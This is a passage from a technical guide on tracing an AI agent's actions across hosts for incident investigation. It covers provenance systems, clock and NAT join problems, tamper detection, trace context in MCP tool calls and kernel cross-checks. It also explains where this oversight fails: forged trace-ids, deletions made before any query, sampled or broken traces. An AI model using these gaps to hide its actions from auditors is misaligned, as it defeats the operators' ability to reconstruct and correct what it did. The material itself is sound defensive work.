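An administrator can print the table with the `conntrack` command, as Fedora Magazine's *Network address translation part 2* explains. But the table covers current connections, and by default Linux drops an entry a couple of minutes after its connection closes normally. Someone investigating last week's run needs a log made at the time. Fedora Magazine's *Network address translation part 3* describes how Linux can report connections as they open and close and send those reports to logging software. The log needs timestamps because the gateway will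 later assign port 40022 to another machine. The gateway's clock needs the same correction as any other.

An agent's traffic often goes through address translation before it leaves the host, because agents are commonly run in containers to confine them. A container is an isolated environment with its own private network address. Docker, a widely used container system, by default gives its first container an address such as 172.17.0.2, which the host translates for outgoing connections. A capture inside the container's network therefore records 172.17.0.2 as the source of a connection that reaches host B from 10.0.0.5. Host A's connection table contains the mapping between the two addresses, so in this case the investigator doesn't need records from a separate gateway.

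Private addresses can also cause false joins. Thousands of machines run a container at 172.17.0.2, and two branch offices may both have a 10.0.0.5. If an investigator pools graphs from both offices, an artifact at one may match an artifact at the other even though no packet passed between them. Ports and times are unlikely to match for any given pair, but the chance grows with the number of hosts and the time tolerance. Adding the name of the office or the container's network to each address before matching removes the ambiguity.

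If the gateway kept no log, the investigator has to match the connection by elimination. For example, host A may be the only machine behind the gateway that connected to port 8443 on host B in that second, and the byte counts may agree. This evidence can be persuasive for a quiet internal service, but it is weak when fifty agents behind one gateway call the same service all day. In that case, it is better to leave the connection unmatched.

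### Proxies and load balancers

Address translation alters one connection, whereas a proxy uses two. Suppose the agent reaches the service through a proxy at 10.0.0.20. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which passes the order on over a connection of its own:

- agent to proxy: `14:03:07, 10.0.0.5:51514, 10.0.0.20:8443`
- proxy to service: `11:20:45, 10.0.0.20:38870, 10.0.0.9:8443`

The proxy's connection to host B began almost three hours earlier because the proxy opened it for another client and kept it for reuse. The artifacts have different times, different kernel-chosen ports and only one address in common. Correcting the clocks won't make them match, because they describe different connections. In the graphs, host A's path ends at 10.0.0.20 and host B's path begins there.

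If the proxy is a cooperating host, its graph connects host A's graph to host B's. Host A's socket artifact matches one on the proxy, host B's matches another, and the proxy's process lies between them. An ancestor query from host B's socket artifact can still return the proxy's other clients along with the agent.

A log that the proxy writes for each connection or request is more precise. HAProxy, a common open-source proxy, can log the client's address and port together with the address and port that it used towards the server. One such line ties the agent's port 51514 to the proxy's port 38870. Some proxies can also announce the original client to the server by sending a short line of text ahead of the client's data:

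`PROXY TCP4 10.0.0.5 10.0.0.20 51514 8443`

With this line, the service can log the agent's real address and port, and the investigator can match that log entry directly to host A's artifact. The service has to write the entry because the kernel's record of the socket on host B doesn't change. The method also requires a separate server connection for each client connection. If clients share a connection, only an identifier attached to each request can distinguish them.

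Load balancers spread incoming connections over several servers. Some end the client's connection and open another, and the investigator can treat those as proxies. Others only rewrite the destination. For example, the agent might connect to 10.0.0.100:8443, and the load balancer would send the packets to 10.0.0.9:8443 with the agent's address still as the source. Hosts A and B then record the same client address but different server addresses, and the load balancer's connection table maps one server address to the other.

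### Taking the key from the packets

SPADE matches the two ends of a connection with a key built from what each host records about that connection. Hi-Fi and CamFlow take their keys from the packets, so they do not need synchronised clocks.

Hi-Fi, the system by Pohly and colleagues, adds an identifier to the options field of the IP header in outgoing packets. Hi-Fi on the receiving host records the identifier, and the investigator looks for the same value in the sender's graph. A machine without Hi-Fi can ignore the identifier and communicate as usual. However, many routers and firewalls drop packets that carry IP options. The identifier also has no protection against forgery, so an attacker who controls part of the network could change it or copy it onto other packets.

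CamFlow matches the two ends of a connection without adding anything to the traffic. It uses the addresses, ports and sequence number that it records in a node for each packet. A sender and a receiver that both run CamFlow record the same values for the same packet. The sequence number gives the packet's position in the data stream, and TCP starts each connection at a number that is hard to predict.

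| | SPADE | Hi-Fi | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join key | Start time, addresses and ports | Identifier added by the sender | Addresses, ports and sequence number |
| Clocks disagree | Match fails | No effect | No effect |
| Port reused | Time separates the connections | Identifier separates them | Sequence number normally separates them |
| Address translated | Match fails | Match holds if the identifier survives | Match fails on the full key |
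| Proxy in between | Match fails | Match fails | Match fails |

CamFlow's approach produces far more nodes. SPADE records a 10-megabyte upload as one connection, but the upload needs about 6,800 packets of ordinary size. The kernels at the two ends may also record different numbers of packets. To reduce processing, a sending kernel often passes blocks of up to 64 kilobytes to the network card, which splits them, and a receiving kernel may merge small packets before it processes them. The sender might then record about 150 large packets, and the receiver several hundred of various sizes. An investigator can deal with this by matching ranges of sequence numbers instead of individual packets.

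An investigator can also use sequence numbers to match a connection across an address-translating gateway that kept no log. Ordinary translation changes the addresses and ports but not the sequence number, although some firewalls replace that too. The investigator can drop the client's address from the key and look for the opening packet's sequence number on both hosts. The number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if host B accepted 1,000 connections in the period under examination, the chance that an unrelated one started with the same number as the agent's is roughly one in 4.3 million.

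## Querying several hosts and checking their answers

The joined graph of hosts A, B and C usually isn't stored in one place. In SPADE, each host stores its own part, and a query has to collect the relevant pieces. Gehani and Tariq made every SPADE installation a peer that accepts queries from other hosts as well as from local users. An investigator on host A can therefore run one query and get a graph covering all three hosts.

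### A descendant query, step by step

Suppose the investigator wants everything that may have depended on the agent's process.

1. SPADE on host A searches the local graph and finds three network artifacts, one for each of the agent's connections.
2. One of them leads to host B, so SPADE on host A asks host B for that artifact's descendants. The other two lead to outside services, which don't take part, so the query stops there.
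3. Host B finds its own copy of the artifact, then the service that read from the connection, then the service's connection to host C. It passes the query on to host C.
4. Host C finds the database process and the data file, and returns them.
5. SPADE on host A joins the pieces at the matching artifacts.

The result includes the two outside sockets and the path between the agent and the data file. An ancestor query from the data file returns the same path.

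An ancestor query travels between hosts the same way, but in the opposite direction. If the investigator already has both endpoints in mind, such as the instruction file on host A and the data file on host C, a path query narrows the results to nodes that are both descendants of the first and ancestors of the second.

A host can query several others at once, so the waiting time depends mainly on the longest chain of hosts and much less on the number of hosts.

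### The depth limit

Ancestor and descendant queries are together called lineage queries, and each one carries a maximum depth, d. The definition is recursive:

`L(v, 0) = v`

`L(v, d) = G(v) ∪ L(p₁, d − 1) ∪ L(p₂, d − 1) ∪ …`

For an ancestor query, p₁, p₂ and so on are the nodes that v depends on directly, and G(v) consists of v, those nodes and the edges between them. For a descendant query, p₁, p₂ and so on are the nodes that depend directly on v.

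If we count each matched pair of artifacts as one node, the agent is one step from the A–B connection, two from the service, three from the B–C connection, four from the database and five from the data file. A query with d = 4 would return the database process but not the file it changed.

Without a limit, the answer can become very large. If every node had ten direct descendants, there could be 100,000 nodes at the fifth step and 100 million at the eighth. The limit also guarantees that the query ends even if the graph contains a loop. An order and its reply can form a loop between the agent and the service because SPADE doesn't create a new version of a process when its state changes.

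In one test, SPADE's developers copied a file from one host to another and queried its descendants to a depth of eight. The two hosts' graphs together had 164,731 nodes, and the query returned 2,610. That is small enough to work with, but the depth limit may have excluded some descendants. An investigator can check by raising the limit by one. If no new nodes appear, the query has reached everything the hosts can return.

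### Keeping records on each host or in one store

Alternatively, every host can upload its records to a central store that handles all queries. *Sketching Distributed Data Provenance* (Malik, Gehani and colleagues, 2013) lists easier maintenance, efficient storage and access control among the advantages. But the hosts then upload many records that nobody will ever query. If each host produced 1 GB an hour, roughly the rate at which TRACE's datasets grew, a hundred hosts would upload 2.4 TB a day. The store's network connection can become a bottleneck, and if the store fails, nobody can query anything. An intruder who breaks into the store can tamper with every host's history.

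*Efficient Querying of Distributed Provenance Stores* (Gehani, Kim and Malik, 2010) gives further reasons to keep records on the hosts that create them. Queries about local data are fast, a host that has been offline doesn't need to synchronise with a central service, and users keep control of their own records. Control matters most when the hosts belong to different organisations, which may be willing to answer particular queries but not to hand over all their records.

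The drawback is that investigators can lose the records. People often delete an agent's container or virtual machine after a run, and an intruder who controls a host can delete its records. A copy uploaded during the run would survive both. A reasonable compromise is to upload the records of the agent's own host continuously and leave the other hosts' records where they are.

### Finding the right hosts with sketches

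A path query that moves from host to host gets slower with every host on the path, because it must reach each one to find the next. Malik and colleagues speed this up with provenance sketches, compact summaries of a graph. A host can use them to identify the other hosts on the path and contact them all at once.

The sketches build on the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the software applies several hash functions to it, each of which picks one bit to set to 1. To test for an item later, the software checks the same bits. If any bit is 0, the software never added the item. If all are 1, the item is probably there, although other items may together have set those bits.

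Malik and colleagues' matrix filter records which connections are ancestors of which, whereas an ordinary Bloom filter records only membership of a set. The matrix filter has a row of m bits, and each bit in the row has its own block of m bits. Suppose the hash functions pick bits 2 and 7 for the B–C connection, and bits 1 and 5 for the A–B connection. To record that A–B is an ancestor of B–C, SPADE sets bits 2 and 7 in the row, then sets bits 1 and 5 in both of those bits' blocks. To test the relationship later, it checks that bits 2 and 7 in the row are set, keeps only the bits that are 1 in both blocks, and looks for 1 and 5 among them. A connection that hashes to bits 1 and 6 would fail this test, because bit 6 is still 0.

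When a host accepts a connection, SPADE fetches the sender's filter and copies the connection's ancestors into the receiver's filter. The receiver's filter can therefore include connections between other hosts.

Malik and colleagues tested this on the provenance of a speech-processing job, which had 11,204 file and process nodes and 35,948 edges. They split the graph across eight hosts at three sites and also made an artificial chain of connections through nine hosts. Without sketches, path queries took longer as the path crossed more hosts, but with sketches the time stayed roughly constant, even for the nine-host chain. False positives were rare in 100,000 random lookups, and a false positive causes only an unnecessary request to a host.

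Each filter took up only 420 bits, but each workload had just 16 network artifacts. A busy internal service handles thousands of connections, and every earlier connection can count as an ancestor of each new one. A filter that small would soon fill with 1s and rule out almost nothing. Malik and colleagues used an m of 20 in their tests and recommend 100 to 500 for applications that use the network heavily.

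Long-lived connections cause a more serious problem. In the invented run, the service opened its connection to the database six hours before the agent's order. If SPADE copies the ancestors only when a connection begins, host C's filter won't include the A–B connection, and a lookup will wrongly rule out the path. The slower query from host to host would still find the path.

Sketches also help less when the investigator doesn't know where an effect ended up, because they speed up path queries, which need two known endpoints. Someone who asks what an agent changed usually knows only one.

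### Comparing an answer with earlier ones

Host B's answer may be wrong even if the query reaches it. Host B may have lost records, or it may have reused an old answer from host C instead of sending a new query. Somebody who controls host B may also have altered its records to hide something.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a method they call discrepancy detection, which can detect some of these problems. It relies on history only growing. A later answer from host B may contain more than an earlier one, but it should still include everything B has already reported.

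To compare answers, SPADE gives each node and edge an identifier based on its contents:

`node identifier = hash(the node's labels and values)`

`edge identifier = hash(the identifiers of its two nodes, the edge's labels and values)`

Suppose host B reports that its connection to the database opened at 08:00:02, and someone later changes the time to 15:00:00 to make the connection look unrelated to the order. The change gives new identifiers to the node and every edge attached to it. Any alteration therefore shows up as a deletion, because the checker finds that the old node and edges are missing and new ones have appeared.

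Host A keeps earlier answers in a cache. Let V_c and E_c be the cached nodes and edges that the new answer should contain, and V_r and E_r the ones it does contain. The discrepancy count is:

`dc = |V_c \ V_r| + |E_c \ E_r| + dangling edges + dangling nodes`

The first two terms count dangling edges, which lack one of their end nodes, and dangling nodes, which have no edge leading to them. Either suggests that someone removed part of the graph, because an unaltered answer to a lineage query is a single connected graph. If the count is above zero, SPADE reports the discrepancy instead of adding the answer to the cache.

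Each host also signs its answers, so host B can't alter host C's answer without invalidating the signature. Host B could still pass on an old answer from host C, because the signature on it remains valid. To prevent this, host A includes a new random number in each query, and host C must sign that number along with its answer.

The check takes little time. In the file-copying test, SPADE's developers removed up to 90 nodes and 90 edges from the remote answer. Checking for the missing items added less than 0.4% to the query time, most of which was spent waiting for the network.

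The check catches more when host A has cached more. If half of a large answer is in the cache and ten random elements are missing, the chance that the check misses all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But someone who wants to hide a deletion may need to remove only one or two elements, and the check has a one in two chance of missing a single element. In another test, the developers started with seven cached answers and discarded them one at a time. The number of undetected discrepancies rose as the cache shrank, and with an empty cache the check found nothing.

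A discrepancy doesn't prove tampering, because each host sets its own retention period and host B may have deleted old records on schedule. The investigator has to ask about host B's retention period before accusing anyone.

### Storing filters instead of graphs

Ahmad and colleagues note that whole-network provenance can reach terabytes even for a small network, so hosts can't cache everything. They can exchange Bloom filters of their node and edge identifiers instead. If host A holds a node from an earlier answer, it can test whether host B's current filter still contains that node. A false positive makes a deleted node look present, so the check misses the deletion.

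For a filter with m bits, n items and k hash functions, the false positive rate is approximately:

`(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k`

With 100 bits per item and nine hash functions, this is less than one in a billion. A graph with 574,217 nodes and edges, the size of the larger graph in the file-copying test, would need a filter of about 7 MB. Hosts can save more space by merging filters, but the merged filter has to hold all their items in the same number of bits. SPADE's developers found that merging ten filters raised the false positive rate to 1%. The formula gives a similar rate of 0.9%, since ten times as many items leaves 10 bits for each.

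An investigator can use a filter to confirm that a node has disappeared, but can't recover the node from it because the filter's contents can't be listed. It therefore makes sense to keep full answers for the hosts that matter most.

### Omissions made from the start

Discrepancy detection can't find something that host B never reported. If an intruder deletes the record of the database connection before anyone queries host B, every answer will lack it. The check also misses false records that host B adds to every answer.

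This is a serious weakness in incident work because the first query often comes after the incident. An organisation benefits only if it routinely queries its hosts and keeps the answers, or has the hosts circulate filters while nothing seems wrong.

In the invented run, the investigator can also check host B's graph against host C's, which has an artifact for the connection from host B. If host B's graph has no matching artifact, the investigator has found a gap without using the cache. The gap may still have an innocent cause, such as a clock error or a record lost under load.

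### Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a host

SPADE assumes that its own software, the operating system and the hardware on each host are trustworthy. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) instead assumes that an attacker may control any number of the machines, including their provenance software, and that the investigator trusts only her own computer.

Their method guarantees that if a fault affects at least one correct host, the investigator can trace it to at least one faulty host that misbehaved or refused to answer. It also guarantees that an attacker can't make a correct host look faulty. The answers may be incomplete, but they show where parts are missing.

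The method starts with a log on each host of the messages it sends and receives, along with its local inputs. A hash chains each entry to the ones before it:

`h_k = H(h_(k−1) ‖ t_k ‖ y_k ‖ c_k)`

H is a hash function, t_k is the time of entry k, y_k is its type, c_k is its content, and the double bars mean concatenation. Changing or deleting an entry changes every hash after it.

When host A sends the order, it signs its latest hash and includes the signature. Host B checks and stores the signature, logs the order's arrival, and returns an acknowledgement with a signature on its own latest hash. Each host now holds a signature that commits the other to its whole log up to that point. If host B later removes the order from its log, the log will no longer produce the hash that host B signed. Host B could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, but the investigator can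 check for this by collecting host B's signatures from several hosts and comparing them.

To answer a query, the investigator retrieves the relevant part of host B's log, checks it against a signature and reruns host B's software on the logged inputs. This rebuilds host B's part of the provenance graph. Each node in it then has a colour:

- black if the log and the rerun support it;
- red if they show that the host misbehaved;
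- yellow if the host hasn't responded.

This can expose an omission made from the start. If the service should have written to the database after receiving the order, but host B's log shows no message to host C, the rerun won't match the log. The method can still miss secret messages between compromised hosts if those messages never affect a correct host.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system, SNooPy, on Quagga (internet routing), Chord (distributed lookup) and Hadoop (large-scale data processing). In one test, they tampered with a Hadoop machine so that a word count reported 10,000 occurrences of "squirrel". A query showed that one machine had contributed 9,993 of them, and rerunning its task showed that only two of those were genuine. SNooPy found the source of the fault in every query they tried, but its overhead varied widely.

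| Cost | Lowest measured | Highest measured |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 0.2% extra (Hadoop) | About 16 times the original (Quagga) |
| Log per host per week | 665 MB (Chord) | 7.3 GB (Quagga) |
| Time to answer a query | Under 5 seconds (Chord and one Quagga query) | 68 seconds (Hadoop) |
| Download per query | 133 kB (Quagga) | 20.8 MB (Hadoop) |

Traffic varied so much because SNooPy adds about 365 bytes to each message, whatever its size. Quagga's messages averaged 68 bytes and Hadoop's about a megabyte. Sending Quagga's messages in batches every 100 milliseconds cut its traffic factor from 16.1 to 4.8. An order of 4 kilobytes would grow by about 9%, which seems acceptable. The figures would differ today, partly because Zhou and colleagues used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are now considered too short.

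The rerun is the harder requirement for an agent, because it works only if the software always does the same thing with the same inputs. A language model's output can vary from one call to the next, so host A would have to log each reply from the model as an input. But SNooPy can't automatically detect a host that falsifies its own inputs. For software whose decisions can't be reproduced, Zhou and colleagues offer "maybe" rules. Such a rule might allow, but not require, the agent to send an order after reading its instructions. The graph would then show what the order could have depended on, but the rerun couldn't test whether the agent's decision was genuine.

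SNooPy also doesn't handle partial deployment and can't be added after an incident. It better suits an organisation's own internal services, where one operator can install it everywhere and the software behaves predictably.

### What a host may withhold

Zhou and colleagues mostly assume that the investigator is allowed to see everything. If another company runs host B, its graph may contain customers' names, file paths and details of unrelated work. *Practical Provenance Privacy Protection* (Gehani, Ahmad and Irshad, 2021) describes three ways for a SPADE host to limit what it discloses.

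The host can remove or generalise sensitive values before it returns a graph. It can also encrypt selected values so that only people with suitable keys, such as those with the role of auditor, can read them. Encryption suits an investigation better because host B's owner can give out keys later without producing the graph again. The third option is to return only statistics, with random noise added to protect individuals. Gehani and colleagues were still adding this option to SPADE when they wrote. These statistics can't show which path led from an order to a database.

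Removing values doesn't always hide them. Gehani and colleagues give the example of a file named after a patient, which someone renames before sharing. Even if host B blanks out the details of one version, the graph still shows a rename, and the other version has the same size and modification time. Someone could compare that size and time with an email log to identify the patient.

Redaction can also interfere with the methods described above. If host B removes the client's address from a network artifact, host A can't match the artifact. Because a node's identifier depends on its contents, a redacted node gets a new identifier, so the discrepancy check could flag a stricter privacy setting as tampering. Host B could also send the original identifier, but an outsider could then use it to test guesses at the missing values. The organisations should agree in advance which fields to leave unredacted,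 including the connection's addresses, ports and start time.

Once host B sends an ordinary copy of its records to another machine, it loses control over who reads them there. *Privacy-preserving Network Provenance* (Zhang, O'Neill and colleagues, 2017) proposes using searchable encryption and its more general form, structured encryption, which let a machine search encrypted data without decrypting it. Host B can then store its encrypted graph elsewhere and still control which parts each user can query. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and report that it was practical for both maintaining and querying provenance. With such a system, host B's owner might agree to store a copy centrally before anything goes wrong. An investigator would still need the owner's authorisation, but could query the copy even if host B no longer existed.

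## Following one request through a service you run

An investigator can follow the joined graphs of hosts A, B and C from the agent to the database, but the path runs through an order service that many clients share. Suppose 20 clients send the service a total of 200 requests in ten minutes, and each request adds one row to the database. The agent sent only the 60th request. A single long-lived process on host B reads all 200 requests and sends all 200 rows to host C.

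A descendant query on the agent's request returns 141 writes to the database connection, one from that request and 140 that came later. An ancestor query on the last write returns all 200 requests. Recording separate versions of the process rules out the 59 writes before the agent's request, but it can't distinguish the agent's row from the later ones.

Timing can identify the agent's write only if the service finishes each request before it reads the next. In that case, the write that follows the 60th request is the agent's. If the service works on a dozen requests at once, any of a dozen writes could be the agent's.

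### Reading the database traffic

Bates, Hassan and colleagues (2017), in *Transparent Web Service Auditing via Network Provenance Functions*, separate requests by interpreting the messages that a web service sends to its database. Their network provenance function is a proxy between the two. The application and the database stay as they are, but the web server needs a small change. For the agent's order, the method would work like this:

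1. The web server assigns the order to a worker process. Before the worker starts, the server sends a central recorder a new identifier for this piece of work, the client's address and the worker's process ID.
2. The worker sends its SQL statement to the proxy. The proxy parses it, passes it to the database and reports the tables and columns it names.
3. The recorder looks up which process owns the connection to the proxy, and so which request that process was handling.
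4. After the worker has replied to the agent, the server reports that the piece of work has ended.

The graph now links the agent's request to one database statement instead of 141 writes. This works because Bates and colleagues ran Apache in a mode where every worker is a separate process, so a process ID identifies one request at a time. They added one header file and two function calls to Apache. The invented order service handles everything in one process, so its operator would first have to split it into worker processes or find another way to mark which request each statement belongs to.

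The proxy has to parse SQL carefully, because a statement can ask for every column with an asterisk, rename columns or nest one query inside another. It uses a copy of the database's schema to expand the asterisk, and it traces renamed columns back to their real names. It also marks columns that a statement uses only as a condition, because the results can still reveal something about them. For example, a query for the names of employees who earn over a million reveals something about their salaries without returning them.

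The proxy discards literal values, however. Consider these two statements:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 4117`

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id > 0`

The first cancels one order and the second could cancel every order in the table. Both produce the same graph, in which the request changed `orders.status` and used `orders.id`. To find out which rows changed, the investigator needs the database's log or a proxy that keeps the text of each statement. Bates and colleagues' parser for SOAP, an older format for calling functions on other machines, does keep the arguments and the reply.

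The SQL version added between 0.7 and 1 millisecond to each connection, or 9.3% to 11.6%, in tests on three applications: a DVD shop, an auction site and a wiki. Most of the delay came from sending events to the recorder, while parsing took about 0.05 milliseconds on average. Querying the recorder for the ancestors of a reply took 1.23 milliseconds on average.

As evidence of accuracy, the paper describes three staged attacks that the system explained correctly, but it doesn't report an error rate. One was an SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web application to run a query the attacker chose. The graph linked the attacker's address to the customer and order data that the query returned. But the application was a toy that passed SQL straight to the database, so this attack didn't test the method on a complicated service.

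The method would be most likely to fail when work continues after the request ends. If the order service put the order in a queue and replied at once, a different process might write the row a minute later. The proxy would receive the SQL statement, but the recorder would have no open request to attach it to. An intruder who takes over the web server can also act without sending any SQL, so Bates and colleagues run the servers on a kernel that captures provenance too.

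### Replaying the service

*Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes RTAG, a system for finding out what happened inside a process by running it again. RTAG logs each program's system calls and saves the inputs that the program couldn't reproduce, such as data from files and the network. An investigator can later feed those inputs to the same program to make it repeat the same steps. During this replay, the investigator can run analysis that would slow a live service several times over.

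During the replay, RTAG gives each byte of input a tag. An instruction that copies a byte also copies its tag, and an instruction that combines two bytes gives the result both tags. If the agent ordered "toner", the bytes of that word in the database row carry tags that lead back to the agent's connection. The other 199 rows carry tags from other requests.

RTAG can follow the tags between hosts without adding anything to TCP traffic. TCP delivers bytes in order, so the 500th byte that host A sends is the 500th byte that host B receives, even if the two programs use different numbers of system calls. UDP can lose messages, so RTAG adds a four-byte sequence number to the start of each UDP message.

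A tag that identifies a byte across all hosts takes 208 bits, so tagging every byte this way would use a lot of memory. Each replay therefore uses short local tags, which RTAG translates afterwards. If the 200 requests average 300 bytes, the replay must distinguish 60,000 bytes of input, so two-byte tags are enough because they have 65,536 possible values. Local tags also let replays run in parallel, because the service's replay doesn't have to wait for the agent's replay to supply its tags.

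One test by Ji and colleagues resembles the agent's order. A web page on a client machine injected a false user profile into a server's database, and another program later used the profile to produce payroll records. The original graph had about 5,300 nodes and 89,000 edges. RTAG first used the graph to discard everything the page couldn't have affected, which left 33 nodes and 711 edges. It then replayed 14 processes in 342 seconds and traced the data from the page to the payroll records.

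For 15 queries across six staged incidents, every data flow that RTAG returned matched what had happened. This is good evidence that the method can separate flows that an ordinary graph would merge, but 15 queries on incidents the developers staged can't establish an error rate for a busy production service. The replays took between 79 and 705 seconds, which was 64% to 92% less than running them one after another. Recording used about 1.5 GB a day on a small code server, or about 45 GB a month, and 2.5 to 4 GB a day on a student's desktop.

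The main obstacle to using RTAG is that every host must have its modified kernel installed before the incident. The prototype ran on Ubuntu 12.04, a version of Linux from 2012. RTAG treats any host without the modified kernel as a black box, identified only by address and port.

For an agent that uses a remote model, the model provider is such a host. RTAG could trace the bytes of the order back to the model's reply, but it couldn't show which part of the prompt led the model to write them. Tags of this kind also generally track data but not the decisions based on it. If the service reads "cancel" in a request and writes its own fixed word, "cancelled", into the database, no byte of that word comes from the request, so the replay may not show a link between the request and the database entry.

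### Passing an identifier along

A cheaper method is to have each service log a trace context and pass it on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines an HTTP header called `traceparent` to carry it. Its value looks like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version (`00`) | 2 characters | Version of the format |
| trace-id (`0af7…319c`) | 32 characters | Identifies the whole chain of requests |
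| parent-id (`b7ad…3331`) | 16 characters | The caller's identifier for this request |
| flags (`01`) | 2 characters | `01` means the caller may have recorded the request, `00` means it didn't |

Suppose the software running the agent creates this value and sends it with the order. The service on host B logs it. When the service writes to the database, it keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with an identifier for its own request:

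| From | To | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01` |
| B | C | `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01` |

The service can't send the second value to the database as an HTTP header because the database uses its own protocol. A common solution is to add the value to the SQL statement as a comment. The database ignores the comment when it runs the statement but can log it with the rest of the text.

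The investigator can then work backwards from the row. Host C's log has the statement that inserted it, with the parent-id `00f067aa0ba902b7`. Host B's record for that identifier shows that the service was handling request `b7ad6b7169203331`, which Host A's log lists as the agent's order. Tracing tools call each of these records a span. If every client starts its own trace, the other 199 requests have different trace-ids, and a search for the agent's trace-id returns only its own order.

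Every service on the path has to read the header, log it and send it on. Most teams use a library for this, such as one from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting traces. The header adds about 70 bytes to a request. Storing the spans usually adds more overhead, and the amount depends on how many the services keep. W3C's standard defines a format and gives no figures for overhead or accuracy, so its overhead can't be compared directly with that of the other two methods. Wong and Chen point to Dapper, Google's tracing system, as evidence that tracing can reconstruct requests through large services at low overhead.

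Traces are often missing because teams record only a sample of requests to save money. If the order service keeps one trace in 100, it will keep about two of the 200, and there is a 99% chance that the agent's order isn't one of them. Sampling works well for studying typical delays but poorly for establishing what an agent did. An organisation can instead record every request from its agents and sample the rest.

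A trace also breaks if one service fails to pass the header on. The next service finds no `traceparent` and starts a new trace, so the agent's order appears as two unrelated traces. Some services restart the trace deliberately. W3C allows this when a request goes to or comes from an outside organisation, because the identifier could reveal which requests belong together.

The header also doesn't prove who sent a request. Any client that obtains the agent's trace-id can attach it to its own requests. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching trace-ids to make monitoring data unusable. The investigator should therefore check the account or client address that the service logged with each request.

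### Trace context in agents' tool calls

An agent often reaches an internal service through a tool server, so the trace has to get through the tool call first. MCP messages can travel over local streams, which have no HTTP headers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP therefore put the identifier inside the message, in a metadata field called `_meta`, as Cole explains in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (2025). If the agent placed its order with an MCP tool called `place_order`, the main part of the message would look like this:

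```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {"item": "toner", "quantity": 40},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The tool server then has to copy the trace-id from `_meta` into the HTTP header of its own request to host B.

Several MCP libraries already worked this way when Cole proposed making it part of the specification. The revision of 28 July 2026 adopted the proposal, and the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among the minor changes. Agreed names matter because a server that looks for `traceparent` won't find the same value under another name. A similar proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, recommends reserving the same names so that traces work across the two protocols.

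Trace context is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The specification requires the W3C format only when a message includes trace context, so a server can follow the specification and leave no trace of an agent's call.

The same revision makes the identifier more important, because it removed the session ID that used to link an agent's calls. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request is now self-contained, and any copy of a server can handle it. A client may also mix unrelated requests on one connection, so an investigator can't assume that all requests on a connection belong to one conversation.

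The other values in an MCP message are weaker join keys. Each request has an ID, but a client may reuse it after receiving a reply. The client supplies its own name, and the protocol doesn't verify it. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the call again with a new ID. If the server had already placed the order, the agent's one tool call could lead to two orders with different request IDs.

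Support also varies between libraries. Kludex (2026) proposed a change to the official Python library that creates spans on both client and server, but records them only if the developer has set up OpenTelemetry. The official Ruby library passes the identifiers through unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*). Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the identifiers to outgoing tool calls. With version 1 of the Python library, Strands has to patch the library's internals before a server in the same process can read the identifiers. Version 2 of the library handles them itself.

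Gateways between agents and tools can break the trace too. *OpenTelemetry Integration*, IBM's documentation for its ContextForge gateway, distinguishes pooled sessions, which the gateway reuses, from non-pooled ones, and describes the non-pooled ones as passing on trace context. The safest test is to send one tool call with a known trace-id through the whole system and look for that trace-id in every log.

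### Checking a trace against the kernel's record

Wong and Chen object that traces lack "observation independence" because the software under investigation writes them. If a tool has no tracing code, its effects don't appear. If the tracing code runs before the action, the span may describe something that never happened. They also point out that a shared request identifier shows that two records concern the same request, but not that one event caused the other. For example, a library might attach the agent's trace-id to a routine cleanup job that happened to start while the service was handling the order.

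The objection is sound, but it is an argument for keeping a second record, not for ignoring traces. Where host B also has whole-system capture, the investigator can compare the two. Suppose B's span claims that the service received the agent's order at 14:03:07.413, inserted a row and replied at 14:03:07.471. The kernel's record should then show:

- a connection from the agent's address and port, 10.0.0.5:51514;
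- a read from that connection;
- a write to the database connection before the reply.

If the kernel recorded no write to the database in those 58 milliseconds, either the span is wrong or the recorder missed an event. A write recorded when no span was open means the service did something its tracing code left out. The comparison can also expose a borrowed trace-id, because the kernel's record would show the request coming from a different client. Making the comparison requires a capture tool that records individual reads and writes.

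The kernel's record is more useful for disproving a trace than for proving one. When a dozen requests are in progress, a write at 14:03:07.455 fits all dozen spans equally well. The record shows that the service sent something to the database, but only the trace indicates that it was the agent's row. Capture on host C doesn't settle this, because its graph has no node for the row.

The other two methods depend less on what the service reports. A network provenance function reads the SQL itself, although it relies on the modified web server to report when each request starts and ends. RTAG works from recorded inputs and needs no tracing code in the service. Full tracing of agents' requests, with kernel capture as a check, is probably sensible for most internal services because both can run all the time. RTAG's precision would justify its overhead mainly on a few critical hosts, if someone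 maintained a version for current kernels.

ExecWeave links a command in an agent's log to a process on the host only if it finds exactly one compatible process within a time window, which is up to three seconds by default. In Wong and Chen's tests, it correctly made no link when there were several candidates. But when they removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave linked the command to the wrong one. The same could happen on host B if the recorder dropped the agent's write and kept another client's, so the investigator needs to know whether the recorder lost events before trusting a match that looks unique.

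## Recording the request before it is encrypted

In the invented run, the cloud provider won't supply a provenance graph, so an investigator can't follow the deletion into its machines. But the text of the deletion request was in the agent's memory on host A just before TLS encrypted it, and the provider's reply was there just after decryption. Four kinds of recorder on the agent's side can keep some or all of that text:

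- a hook on the TLS library;
- an outbound proxy that decrypts traffic;
- a gateway that tool calls pass through;
- the log of the agent's framework, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools.

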